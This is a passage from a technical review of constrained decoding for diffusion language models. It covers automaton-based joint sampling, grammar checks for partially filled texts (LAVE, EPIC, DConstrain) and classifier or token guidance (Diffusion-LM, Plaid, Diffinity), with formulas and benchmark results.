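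With the probabilities from the DINGO example, the backward pass gives $\beta_1 = 1$ for state D, because either symbol completes a number that begins with a digit. For state P it gives 0.3, the probability that a digit follows the point. Therefore

$$Z = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

The sampler chooses "1" first with probability $0.4/0.58$, or about 0.69. It returns "1." with probability 0.48, ".1" with 0.31 and "11" with 0.21. A mask applied from left to right would also avoid "..", but it would choose "." first with probability 0.6 and so return ".1" almost twice as often as it should, because the mask doesn't account for how likely a valid ending is after each choice.

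The same calculation gives the probability of each token at each position once the invalid texts are excluded. Dang and Ermon use these values to decide which positions to fill first. The probability of the point in the first position falls from 0.6 to 0.31 under the constraint, so the sampler would no longer treat the point as the more likely symbol.

This inference requires only a separate distribution for each position, so it isn't limited to masked diffusion. A continuous model with softmax rounding also provides these distributions when it converts its final vectors to tokens.

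For an automaton with $|S|$ states and $|E|$ pairs of states joined by at least one token, the backward pass takes $O(L(|S|^2 + |E|\,|V|))$ operations and the forward pass $O(L(|S| + |V|))$. The arithmetic is modest, but the sampler has to process positions one after another at every denoising step, and graphics processors handle long chains of small operations poorly. On 200 function-calling tasks with Dream, this version took 51.9 seconds per output, compared with 24.3 seconds without a constraint.

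### Shortening the chain

Dang and Ermon therefore developed a version that works on many parts of the text at once. For each position, a matrix holds the total probability of moving from one state to another:

$$M_i(s,s') = \sum_{v:\;\delta(s,v)=s'} p_i(v)$$

Multiplying the matrices of neighboring positions gives the probabilities of moving between states over the whole stretch. For a text of eight tokens, the sampler multiplies the eight matrices in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The multiplications within each round can run in parallel.

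The sampler then works back down, drawing states before tokens. It first draws an accepting state for the end of the text. Next it draws the state after the fourth token, then the states after the second and sixth, and then the remaining four. To draw the state at a midpoint $m$ between positions $a$ and $b$, it uses

$$P(s_m \mid s_a, s_b) \propto M_{a:m}(s_a, s_m)\,M_{m:b}(s_m, s_b)$$

where $M_{a:m}$ is the product of the matrices for positions $a+1$ to $m$. Once the state at the midpoint is known, the two halves no longer depend on each other, and the sampler can handle them at the same time. When it has all the states, it draws all eight tokens together, each from the tokens that lead from one chosen state to the next.

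The tree version reduces the number of sequential rounds from $O(L)$ to $O(\log L)$. For a text of 256 tokens, it needs eight rounds of multiplication instead of the chain's 256 steps. Dang and Ermon prove that it samples from exactly the same distribution $q$.

Multiplying the matrices takes more arithmetic, raising the total to $O(L(|S|^3 + |E|\,|V|))$. This was worthwhile on the function-calling tasks, where the tree version took 25.4 seconds per output, only 4 percent more than unconstrained generation. When the processor handled four outputs at once, it generated about 7 percent fewer tokens per second than without the constraint. The schemas in these tasks typically need automata with a few hundred states. Because of the cubic term, the overhead could be much larger for an automaton with ten times as many.

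### Why the finished text is always valid

At each step, the sampler draws a complete text from $q$, keeps some of its tokens and turns the other new positions back into blanks. Separate masks fail because the tokens they keep may have no valid completion. With joint sampling this can't happen, provided that at least one valid text of length $L$ exists:

1. The complete text drawn at a step belongs to $A$ and agrees with all the tokens filled in earlier.
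2. Whichever of its tokens the sampler keeps, the same text remains a valid way to fill the blanks.
3. At the next step, the softmax gives every token in those blanks a probability above zero. $Z$ is therefore positive, and the sampler can again draw a valid text.
4. At the last step, the sampler keeps every token, so the output is itself a text drawn from $A$.

The argument holds regardless of the order in which the sampler fills positions. If each step permanently fills at least one blank, generation ends within $L$ steps. The method therefore guarantees both exclusion and completion. The length limit doesn't truncate the output, because the backward pass counts only endings that reach an accepting state at exactly position $L$. Shorter answers must be padded with filler tokens that the automaton accepts.

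An implementation can still break the guarantee if it removes improbable tokens, a common way to improve sampled text, before the backward pass. If it removes a token that every remaining valid text contains, $Z$ becomes zero and the sampler cannot draw a text.

DINGO's guarantee is weaker because it only requires the block to end in a live state, so the output may be only the beginning of a valid text. All the JSON outputs in the tests by Suresh and colleagues were complete and matched their schemas, but the proof does not guarantee this. For a single block, requiring an accepting state would guarantee a complete, valid text. When a model generates several blocks in turn, each block must also end in a state from which the text can finish in the remaining tokens.

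The guarantee is consistent with the result by Feng and colleagues, which concerns samplers that have no access to the language's rules beyond what the network has learned. A finite automaton can recognize all the texts that a given hidden Markov model can produce, by tracking which hidden states are still possible. With this automaton, joint sampling would have a sequence error rate of zero even in a single step. This only helps when someone can write the rules down, as they can for a tool call, but no one has an automaton that accepts exactly the correct solutions to arbitrary mathematics problems.

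### What remains approximate

The sampler draws exactly from $q$ at each step, but the finished texts don't follow the model's overall distribution with the invalid texts removed, because each step uses a factorized prediction that can give the wrong probability for a valid ending.

Suppose a model fills the first position of a number in one step and the second in the next. It is equally likely to start with "1" or with a point, and it repeats its first symbol with probability 0.9. Without a constraint, it produces "11" and ".." 45 percent of the time each, and "1." and ".1" 5 percent each. While both positions are blank, the model also gives "1" and a point equal probability in the second position, so $q$ gives each of the three valid numbers ("11", "1." and ".1") a probability of 1/3. The sampler therefore starts with a point one time in three. It then has to write "1", although after a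 point the unconstrained model would do so only 10 percent of the time.

| Text | Model's distribution without ".." | Constraint at each step |
|---|---|---|
| "11" | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| "1." | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| ".1" | 0.09 | 0.33 |

All three outputs are valid, but ".1" appears almost four times as often as it should. Autoregressive masks cause a similar distortion when they renormalize one token at a time.

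Generating whole texts without a constraint and discarding the invalid ones would give the correct distribution. Dang and Ermon rule this out because too few texts would be valid, but their measurements suggest that the share of valid texts depends on the task. With ordinary random sampling, 92.9 percent of unconstrained LLaDA's outputs followed the schema on one set of function calls, so a second attempt would seldom be necessary. On another set, only 4.4 percent of unconstrained Dream's outputs did. Even when the average is high, the model may almost never produce a valid text for some prompts, and repeated attempts have no fixed time limit.

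A different inaccuracy arises with *nondeterministic* automata, which can have several next states for the same state and token, so one text can have several accepting paths. The sampler adds up the probability of all paths, which weights each text by its number of accepting paths. If two texts are equally probable under $p$ but one has three accepting paths and the other has one, the sampler returns the first three times as often. The exclusion guarantee still holds because invalid texts have no accepting path. The most probable valid text also stays the same, because finding it requires only the best single path.

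A deterministic automaton avoids this weighting, but it can be exponentially larger. Dang and Ermon used deterministic automata for everything except SQL, where even the nondeterministic ones had up to 19,509 states. Size also limited which rules they could enforce. For 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the automaton has only 21 states and checks the format and the digits given in advance. It doesn't check that the digits in each row, column and box are different, because that would require an exponentially larger automaton.

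The shuffled lists show how quickly the automaton can grow. To prevent repetition, it needs a separate state for each possible set of items that have already appeared. A list of $n$ items has $2^n$ such sets, so four items require 16 states and twenty require more than a million. The method can enforce JSON or program syntax only up to a limited nesting depth.

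## Grammars with nesting when tokens are filled in any order

JSON and most programming languages allow brackets to nest to any depth, which the finite automata required for joint sampling cannot represent. Several groups therefore let a masked diffusion model propose tokens as usual and use the grammar to accept or reject each one. Judging a token is hard when much of the surrounding text is still blank.

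### Why an ordinary parser can't check a text with blanks

A grammar parser uses its stack of open brackets and unfinished rules to determine which tokens may come next. The token missing at a blank might open a bracket, close one or do neither, so more than one stack is possible after it, and each further blank adds more.

Making the diffusion model write strictly from left to right would avoid the problem, but the model could no longer generate tokens in parallel. *Lookahead-then-Verify* tested this approach with four models on C++ tasks. Two of them produced fewer valid programs than they did with no constraint. For LLaDA, the share of valid programs fell from 74.2 to 66.3 percent. In one case, a model repeated the same "if" statement until it reached the length limit.

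When tokens are filled in any order, a check must determine whether the remaining blanks can be filled so that the whole text belongs to the language. Mündler and colleagues call this the *constrained infilling problem*.

### Intersecting the partial text with the grammar

Their solution compares two sets of texts. The first is the language $L$ that the grammar defines. The second, $C_x$, contains every text that agrees with the tokens already in place. If the fixed pieces are $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, with gaps between them, then

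$$C_x = x_1\,\Sigma^*\,x_2\,\Sigma^* \cdots \Sigma^*\,x_n$$

where $\Sigma^*$ stands for any string, including the empty one. This set is regular, so a finite automaton can recognize it. The intersection of a context-free language with a regular one is again context-free, and a program can decide whether a context-free language is empty. The decoder therefore accepts a proposed token only if $L \cap C_x$ still contains at least one text.

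Take the bracket grammar $S \rightarrow (\,S\,)\,S$, in which $S$ can also become nothing, and a text that so far reads "( _ ) _". Suppose the model proposes ")" for the last position. Every completion must now start with "(" and end with "))". This automaton accepts exactly those strings:

| State | On "(" | On ")" |
|---|---|---|
| 0: start | 1 | dead |
| 1: last bracket was "(" | 1 | 2 |
| 2: text ends in one ")" | 1 | 3 |
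| 3: text ends in two or more ")", accepting | 1 | 3 |

The program looks for pairs of states that a balanced string connects:

1. The empty string is balanced and connects every state to itself.
2. From state 1, "(" leads back to state 1 and ")" then leads to state 2. The string "()" therefore connects state 1 to state 2.
3. From state 0, "(" leads to state 1, "()" leads on to state 2, and ")" leads to state 3. The string "(())" therefore connects state 0 to state 3.

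A balanced string now connects the start state to an accepting state, so the intersection isn't empty and the decoder accepts the token. The search has also found a valid completion, "(())". If the model had proposed "(" for the last position, every completion would end with an opening bracket. No balanced string does, so the search would run out of new pairs without reaching an accepting state. The decoder would then reject the token, remove it from the model's distribution and sample again.

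The standard construction produces a large grammar. For a grammar with $|V|$ symbols and $|P|$ rules and an automaton with $|Q|$ states, the combined grammar has a symbol for each original symbol and pair of states, so it has $O(|V||Q|^2)$ symbols. A rule that splits a symbol into two parts also includes the state where the first part ends, so the number of rules grows as $|P||Q|^3$.

Mündler and colleagues reduce this computation in several ways. The usual method first rewrites the grammar, which can square the number of rules, but their rewriting increases the number only linearly. Their search also creates combined rules only as needed and stops once it connects the start state to an accepting one.

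Programming grammars describe *lexemes*, such as numbers, names and operators, which don't line up with the model's tokens. In "123 _ 789", the digits could belong to one long number or two separate ones, or "789" could be the end of a name. The program puts all these readings into one automaton.

### What the check achieved

Mündler and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each generated up to 256 tokens in 32 steps, or eight tokens per step. The models had to write 164 C++ functions, extract data into JSON that followed a given schema in 272 cases, and write 167 molecules in SMILES, a notation for molecules as strings with nested brackets.

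The decoder stopped after 100 rejected proposals or at the token limit. In one version, these cases counted as failures. In the other, the decoder filled the remaining gaps with a valid completion from the search. The table gives the average over the four models, in percent. A C++ function is correct if it passes its tests, and the other outputs are correct if they match a reference answer.

| Task | Valid, no constraint | Valid, proposals checked | Valid, with automatic completion | Correct, no constraint | Correct, with automatic completion |
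|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 26.0 | 42.1 | 99.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| JSON | 59.5 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| SMILES | 67.0 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

For C++, most of the gain in validity comes from automatic completion, which does little to make the programs more useful. With DreamCoder, a model trained for programming, automatic completion raised the share of valid programs from 19.0 to 99.2 percent, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 4.9 to 5.2 percent. The completion search returns a text that the grammar allows, without considering what the model would have written.

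Validity also depends heavily on the number of steps. With 16 steps, or 16 tokens per step, 20.3 percent of Dream's C++ programs were valid with checking alone. With 256 steps, 98.2 percent were valid, with or without the check. Checking each proposal keeps out some bad combinations, but it doesn't make the model's separate predictions more consistent with each other.

This is a concern for continuous models, which produce tokens only at the rounding step and would need to run the check on all positions at once. Their vectors influence one another over many steps before rounding, so the resulting text may be more consistent than a masked model's early predictions. If it isn't, automatic completion would have to supply much of the output.

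### A gap of any length and a gap of one token

Mündler and colleagues attribute most of the failures before automatic completion to a simplification in the test. The test allows any number of tokens in a gap, but a masked diffusion model puts exactly one in each blank.

Suppose every token is a single bracket and the text reads "( _ ) ) ) _". The test accepts this text because it can be completed as "((()))", with two brackets in the first gap and none in the second. But if each blank holds exactly one token, at most two opening brackets can come before the three closing ones, so no valid filling exists. The decoder can therefore accept every token and still reach a text that the model can't finish.

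Automatic completion relies on the same assumption. In one SMILES example, LLaDA had a single blank left where the molecule needed several more symbols. The program wrote them all into that blank, which made the repaired text longer than the space the model had. That is acceptable if the receiving software has no length limit, but it doesn't guarantee completion within a fixed token budget.

An automaton that counts the blanks could fix this, but Mündler and colleagues found that counting takes too much computation in practice. The automaton would need at least one state per position, so a text of 256 tokens would need at least 257 states. Under the cubic bound, each rule could then involve up to about 17 million combinations of states, and the decoder repeats the search for every proposal.

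### Trying out the model's own predictions

*Lookahead-then-Verify* tests actual fillings instead. The paper's method, LAVE, uses the model's predicted distributions for the blanks to guess how the text might continue:

1. It inserts the proposed token and takes the text up to the last filled position.
2. It fills the blanks in this stretch by sampling one token for each, and repeats this to obtain ten different versions.
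3. An ordinary parser checks whether each version can still grow into a valid text.
4. It accepts the proposed token if at least one version passes.

For example, a C++ loop header needs two semicolons. If the text reads "for ( _ _" and the model proposes ")" for the second blank, the intersection test accepts the proposal because it allows the first blank to hold both semicolons. LAVE accepts it only if it can find a single token that fits between the brackets. Normally no such token exists, so LAVE rejects the proposal.

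The intersection test never rejects a token that could work, but it accepts some that lead to a dead end. LAVE accepts a token only after finding a filling of the right length, so it can reject a token that would work if its samples miss every valid filling. In a pilot test on C++ texts with known valid fillings, ten samples included at least one valid filling in 98.1 percent of cases with Dream and 97.3 percent with LLaDA. This rate depends on how good the model's predictions are. If each sample had a 5 percent chance of being valid, ten independent samples would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

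After five rejections in a row, LAVE replaces the beginning of the text with the last version that passed the parser. If that leaves nothing to change, it adds one more token with an ordinary grammar mask. Generation can therefore always continue, at worst one token at a time.

The paper compares LAVE with the method of Mündler and colleagues on the same kinds of task, using 128 steps. These are the average percentages of valid outputs across four models:

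| Task | No constraint | Intersection test | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 87.0 | 94.0 | 99.5 |
| C++ | 77.1 | 89.3 | 93.8 |
| SMILES | 68.1 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The comparison seems to leave out the earlier method's automatic completion. Without automatic completion, Mündler and colleagues' own tests with Dream at 128 steps produced 94.0 percent valid JSON and 90.7 percent valid C++, close to the later paper's 94.9 and 87.6 percent. With it, both rates were 100 percent.

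LAVE's recovery step also accounts for most of its lead on JSON. Without that step, LAVE produced valid JSON in 95.8 percent of cases with LLaDA, compared with 94.8 percent for the intersection test, and in 94.8 percent with Dream, compared with 94.9 percent. The lookahead made more difference on C++, where LAVE without recovery reached 92.7 percent with Dream, compared with 87.6 percent for the intersection test.

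With Dream, LAVE's C++ programs also passed their tests more often, at 33.5 percent compared with 29.1 percent for the intersection test and 25.6 percent without a constraint. The paper calls the added time negligible. This is fair for JSON, where the average time per output rose from 9.0 to 9.3 seconds, but less so for C++, where it rose from 8.0 to 10.2 seconds.

### Checking several tokens at once

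Both methods test proposals one after another, which loses some of the speed of parallel generation. *EPIC* (Jin and Han, 2026) reports that, with DreamCoder at 16 steps, the method of Mündler and colleagues took almost four times as long as unconstrained generation to write C++. Jin and Han's system keeps the intersection test but speeds it up in three ways.

It stores the possible lexemes around each gap, since most stay the same from one proposal to the next. It also searches the nondeterministic automaton directly instead of converting it to a deterministic one for every check. Finally, it lets the decoder accept several tokens together.

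Testing a whole batch of tokens is quick if the batch passes. If it fails, the result doesn't show which tokens conflict, and trying every subset would take exponentially many checks. EPIC first uses a rougher test based on a *regular cover*, a finite automaton that accepts every text in the language and some others. A batch that fails this test can't be valid, so EPIC splits it according to the model's confidence and tries a smaller one. Once a batch passes, the exact grammar check decides whether to accept it.

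Generation with EPIC took an average of 100.2 percent of the unconstrained time across four models, three tasks and five step counts, compared with 123.2 percent for the earlier method. EPIC reduced the figure from 389 to 127 percent when DreamCoder generated C++ at 16 steps. Some runs were faster than unconstrained generation, probably in part because the decoder stops sampling early when it switches to automatic completion. EPIC accepts a text under the same condition as the earlier method, so it doesn't solve the problem of gap length.

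### Does rejecting proposals guarantee a valid text?

Dang and Ermon, who developed joint sampling over automata, object in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* that these methods "do not guarantee constraint satisfaction within a finite sampling budget", because the model may hardly ever propose an acceptable token.

The measurements support them when sampling is used alone. With a limit of 100 rejections, checked proposals led to valid C++ in only 42.1 percent of cases. A higher limit wouldn't always help, because the decoder may have reached a text whose remaining blanks can't be validly filled.

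But the decoders don't rely on sampling alone. Mündler and colleagues claim valid completions "in all settings, up to timeouts by the model". Jin and Han argue explicitly that, because the decoder has checked every accepted token, a valid completion exists whenever the budget runs out, and the program can insert it. They acknowledge that this text doesn't come from the model's distribution. A decoder with a finite sampling budget can therefore still guarantee exclusion, provided that the completion may exceed the original length and the program withholds any output whose check doesn't finish in time.

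The exception for timeouts can matter. Mündler and colleagues also had autoregressive models fill three gaps in existing C++ code. Even with automatic completion, 4 to 17 percent of the results were invalid, depending on the model, and they attribute these errors to timeouts.

*Lookahead-then-Verify* gives no guarantee about the maximum length. Every invalid output in its tests had reached that length, often because the model kept repeating spaces or line breaks.

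Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *DConstrain* that a check of this kind shows that a valid continuation exists, but not how probable it is under the model. Automatic completion doesn't solve this problem. Two tokens can both pass even if one leaves many likely continuations and the other leaves only one, which is very unlikely. Joint inference accounts for that difference at each step, so its outputs should stay closer to what the model would have written without the constraint.

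### What a length limit costs in states

Limiting the length of the text removes the theoretical obstacle to joint inference, because only finitely many texts fit within a given number of tokens, and every finite set of texts is a regular language. A finite automaton can therefore enforce any context-free grammar on a text of limited length, but it may need very many states.

Cao and colleagues calculate the number for brackets of $g$ types, with $g$ greater than one, nested at most $d$ levels deep. The smallest complete deterministic automaton has

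$$1 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{d} g^{\ell}$$

states. It needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, because each requires a different sequence to close it, and one more for texts that are already invalid. With square and curly brackets, as in JSON, the formula gives $2^{d+1}$. That is 32 states for a depth of 4, 2,048 for a depth of 10, and more than two million for a depth of 20. A text of 256 brackets can nest 128 levels deep, and an automaton for all such texts would need more than $10^{38}$ states.

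Keeping the grammar and counting the blanks takes much less computation, because the amount grows with the cube of the length rather than exponentially. Mündler and colleagues still found this too computationally demanding.

DConstrain, the system by Cao and colleagues, performs joint inference without listing every stack in advance. For example, a token made of two closing braces is valid only if the outer object already has all its required fields. DConstrain compiles this test once and, during generation, applies it only to the stacks that the current text can reach. A text with many blanks could still reach many stacks. Cao and colleagues capped nesting at four levels in their compilation tests.

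On 2,495 function-calling tasks, DConstrain finished every output, and every output followed its schema. On the tasks that all the compared methods finished, it generated 1.6 to 17 times as many tokens per second as LAVE and 13 to 30 times as many as EPIC. Cao and colleagues used their own adapted versions of LAVE and EPIC, so an independent comparison might give different ratios.

Like nesting, allowing fields in any order adds states. An object with $k$ required fields then needs at least $2^k$ states, as a shuffled list does, and a context-free grammar for it also grows exponentially. Earlier exact decoders avoided this by fixing the order of the fields, which excludes valid texts. With DiffusionGemma, a model that generates blocks of 256 tokens, DConstrain's outputs always followed their schemas, whether the field order was fixed or free. But 37.3 percent of the function calls were correct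 with a fixed order, compared with 81.6 percent when the model could choose the order.

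## The case for steering the vectors: trained classifiers and token gradients

The decoders described so far accept or reject tokens during generation. A continuous diffusion model has no tokens to reject until its vectors are finished, but a program can adjust the vectors slightly at every step. If a second model can estimate from the unfinished vectors whether the text will have some property, the program can move the vectors in the direction that raises the estimate. This is called *guidance*.

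In 2022, guidance was the main argument for generating text as vectors. Li and colleagues wanted to control properties such as a sentence's *parse tree*, the nested phrases that make up its grammar. A left-to-right model fixes the first half of a sentence before writing the second. FUDGE, an earlier control method, reweights each possible next token with a classifier that reads the unfinished sentence and predicts whether the finished one will meet the condition. Li and colleagues point out that after a single mistake, this classifier gives every continuation a low probability. A diffusion model can adjust every position until the end, so a later step can still repair an early mistake.

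### From Bayes' rule to a gradient step

Let $c$ be the condition. For one denoising step, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\,p(c \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)}{p(c \mid x_t)}$$

Li and colleagues assume that $x_t$ adds no information about $c$ once $x_{t-1}$ is known. The denominator doesn't depend on $x_{t-1}$, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$$

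The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier the second. The classifier trains on noisy vectors because it has to classify unfinished ones.

Without a condition, $x_{t-1}$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Over a short distance, $\log p(c \mid x)$ is roughly linear, with some gradient $g$. Multiplying the two probabilities and completing the square gives

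$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + g \cdot x\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-(\mu+\sigma_t^2 g) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$. A guided sampler usually multiplies the shift by a *guidance scale* $\gamma$:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, t) + \gamma\,\sigma_t^2\,g + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

In one dimension, with $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma_t = 0.1$ and $g = 5$, the mean moves to 0.25 at a scale of 1 and to 0.325 at a scale of 2.5. The noise still has a standard deviation of 0.1.

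Diffusion-LM, the model by Li and colleagues, replaces the single shift with three gradient steps per denoising step. These steps increase

$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$$

The first term pulls the vectors toward the diffusion model's prediction, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the classifier more influence. Li and colleagues found the first term essential for fluent text.

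### What Diffusion-LM controlled

Li and colleagues tested guidance with an 80-million-parameter model trained on 50,000 restaurant reviews. Four of their tasks used a classifier. For each task, they took 200 targets from real reviews and generated 50 sentences per target. The table compares Diffusion-LM with FUDGE and with a GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned separately for each task. All scores are percentages.

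| Task | Classifier | What the score measures | FUDGE | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Diffusion-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a given fact, such as a five-star rating | Language model that predicts the fact from the text | Sentences with the exact value | 69.9 | 89.9 | 81.2 |
| Follow a sequence of parts of speech | Part-of-speech tagger | Words with the right tag | 27.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| Match a parse tree | Parser | Overlap with the target's phrases (F1 score) | 17.9 | 76.4 | 86.0 |
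| Put a type of phrase at a given position | The same parser | Phrases that match exactly | 54.2 | 54.4 | 93.8 |

PPLM, which changes the internal activations of an autoregressive model by gradient steps, scored only 9.9 percent on the first task. Diffusion-LM outperformed even the fine-tuned model on parse trees and phrases, the two tasks that require the most planning. In one generated sentence, it made a phrase one word too long for the target tree, then left out a conjunction so that the remaining phrases matched the tree again.

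Guidance also makes it easy to combine conditions, because a sampler can add the classifiers' log-probabilities and follow the gradient of the sum. Given both a required fact and a parse tree, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 percent on the fact and 74.8 percent on the tree. Both scores are lower than when it was given each condition alone, but FUDGE scored 61.7 and 15.4 percent on the same combination.

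Some of these scores give credit for meeting a constraint only partially. For parts of speech, 90 percent of individual words had the right tag. One of the targets has 14 tags, and if errors were independent, only about 23 percent of the sentences written for it would match completely ($0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$). The F1 score for parse trees also counts partial matches. The 93.8 percent for phrases counts only complete successes, so about one attempt in 16 failed. Nearly one sentence in five lacked the fact it was supposed to state.

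None of this contradicts the paper, which uses its classifiers as soft weights and never claimed to enforce a hard constraint.

### Gradients for autoregressive models

Other researchers applied the same idea to ordinary autoregressive models by treating a whole text as a set of adjustable numbers. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, adjust one score per vocabulary token at each position by gradient steps with added noise. Their "hard" constraint is a large penalty on the text's score. A penalty of 20 multiplies a text's relative probability by $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, so a text that violates the constraint remains possible. COLD included 94.5 percent of the required keywords, compared with 91.0 percent for a specialized search method, but its text was less fluent. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*,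 adjust embeddings instead and raise the weight of a condition for as long as the text violates it. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (2024), a classifier steers a diffusion model's continuous representation of the passage, which then serves as a prompt for an autoregressive decoder. Since that decoder chooses tokens one at a time, it could also apply an ordinary mask.

### Plaid's token guidance

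For simple conditions on words, a continuous model may not need a separate classifier. Plaid, a continuous model from 2023, estimates at every step how probable each token is at each position in the finished text. Plaid still chooses all its tokens only at the end, as *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, calls Plaid the clearest example of steering a model that was trained without conditions.

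To make token $v$ more likely at position $i$, *token guidance* uses the gradient

$$g = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_i(v \mid x_t)$$

The softmax determines how strong this push is. For a logit $\ell_u$ at that position,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial \ell_u} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_v & \text{if } u = v \\ -p_u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the wanted token has a probability of 0.2, the slope for its own logit is 0.8. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is only 0.01, so the push weakens as the token becomes likely. A ban could use the gradient of $\log(1 - p_v)$ instead, whose slope for the banned token's logit is $-p_v$. This push also weakens as the banned token becomes unlikely, whereas a logit mask's effect does not. At a probability of 0.001, the slope is only $-0.001$, so the gradient barely pushes the token down any further.

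Each such gradient concerns one token at one position, so it can't express a rule such as "Orange comes after Apple", which depends on the order of words across the whole text. Words that can be split into tokens in several ways are also difficult, because guidance toward one split doesn't account for the others.

Kim and colleagues disregarded the tokenization problem and tested Plaid's guidance on the three kinds of pattern it could express: a given word at a certain position from the start, the same counted from the end, and two given words anywhere in the sentence. On average, 59.4 percent of the outputs met the condition. They ran the test at a guidance scale of 2.5, the most effective setting for their own method, which computes its gradient from an automaton. Plaid might have done better at a scale chosen for it. Still, a masked diffusion model can easily put a required word at a fixed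 position, because it can start with the word in place.

### Trained classifiers on regular expressions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a trained classifier could steer Plaid toward formal patterns. They used 70 regular expressions derived from JSON schemas and 110 patterns for ordinary sentences. Some of these sentence patterns require one word to appear before another with an exact number of words between them.

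Kim and colleagues trained three classifiers that all received the regular expression and the noise level but differed in what other information they received. For each expression, they created 512 valid examples. The invalid examples included texts that matched a different expression and valid texts with small errors added. They trained each classifier on about 240,000 pairs of text and expression.

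They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random valid example above a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column shows the percentage of sentence patterns for which at least one of the first ten outputs was valid.

| Classifier's view of the text | AUC | Valid JSON (%) | Valid sentences (%) | Sentence patterns met in ten tries (%) |
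|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, Plaid's internal state and token probabilities | 0.81 | 0 | 2.27 | 10.00 |
| Vectors only | 0.74 | 0 | 1.45 | 8.18 |
| Plaid's internal state only | 0.79 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

With the best classifier, the gradient raised the average score from 0.4 to 0.6, as intended, but this had almost no effect on how many outputs were valid.

Kim and colleagues stood to benefit from this result because they were proposing an alternative, and they tried only one guidance scale. Each classifier also had to handle all 180 expressions, and even the best one ranked about one pair in five wrongly. But they trained the classifiers on the same expressions and text length used in the test, which should have made the task easier. Better training or a different scale could well improve on 2 percent, but seems unlikely to produce the near-perfect rates that a format check needs.

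The contrast with Diffusion-LM probably has to do with the type of feedback. Li and colleagues' tagger and parser add up a log-probability for every word or phrase, so the gradient can improve one part of the sentence at a time. A classifier for a regular expression gives a single score for the whole text. Diffusion-LM's targets also came from reviews like those in its training data, while Kim and colleagues suggest that JSON is relatively far from Plaid's.

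### Why a higher score can leave the text invalid

A classifier's score changes smoothly as the vectors move, but the text changes only when a vector rounds to a different token. Suppose the format requires an opening brace, whose embedding is at 0 on a line, and the embedding of an opening parenthesis is at 1. If guidance moves the vector from 0.9 to 0.6, the score from a classifier that measures closeness to the brace rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Nearest-embedding rounding still outputs the parenthesis because 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0.

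Even when tokens do change, a format usually requires every token to be correct. Suppose a format fixes every token in a 64-token text, the length Kim and colleagues used, and guidance raises each token's chance of being correct from 90 to 95 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance of a valid text rises from about 0.1 percent to 3.8 percent. A classifier that scores a text by how much of it looks right would show a clear improvement, but more than 96 percent of the outputs would still be invalid.

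Following the gradient can also amplify the classifier's mistakes. It can lead to high-scoring vectors that are unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the score may mean very little. In preliminary experiments, Kumar and colleagues found that most of the solutions their method rated highly were garbled text. They avoided this by moving every vector to the nearest embedding after each step, much as Diffusion-LM's clamping trick does with the model's predictions.

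### Why a finite push excludes nothing

Guidance moves only the center of the Gaussian, so noise in the last step can still reach forbidden cells. If guidance moves the center to five standard deviations from the boundary of a forbidden cell, the noise will still cross that boundary about once in 3.5 million draws. A larger guidance scale makes this rarer, but no finite scale makes it impossible.

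Some flow models add no noise at each step, but they can still reach forbidden cells because their starting vectors are random. If the guided velocity changes smoothly enough and the steps are infinitely small, the process maps the space of starting vectors one-to-one onto the whole space of final vectors. Every forbidden cell with positive volume is then reached from a set of starting vectors that has positive probability. A real sampler takes larger steps, which can break the one-to-one mapping, but nothing ensures that the cells it misses are the forbidden ones.

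With a perfect classifier and infinitely small steps, guidance would exclude forbidden texts, because the sampler would follow the model's distribution given the condition, in which those texts have probability zero. Near the end of sampling, the probability of meeting the condition approaches zero for vectors inside a forbidden cell, so its logarithm falls toward minus infinity and the gradient near the boundary grows without limit. But a trained network gives finite gradients, and Diffusion-LM applies them over only 200 denoising steps.

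## Steering the vectors with an automaton's acceptance probability

Diffinity, a method by Kim and colleagues, steers the vectors without a trained classifier. It uses an automaton to calculate how likely the current vectors are to produce a valid text, then moves them in the direction that raises this probability. When Kim and colleagues used trained classifiers to steer Plaid toward regular expressions, the share of valid outputs barely increased. They conclude that continuous models can obey formal syntax, although their best results still include invalid outputs.

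### From an automaton to a gradient

Before generation, Diffinity converts the regular expression into an automaton that accepts every tokenization of a valid string. It then repeats these steps as Plaid removes the noise:

1. Plaid's transformer, which has 1.3 billion parameters, reads the current vectors $x_t$ and gives a separate token distribution for each position in the final text.
2. For each position $k$, Diffinity builds the same matrix $M_k$ of transitions between automaton states as the tree version of joint sampling.
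3. It starts with a row vector $r$ that gives the start state a probability of one, and multiplies it by the matrices in order. The result is the probability of ending in each state.
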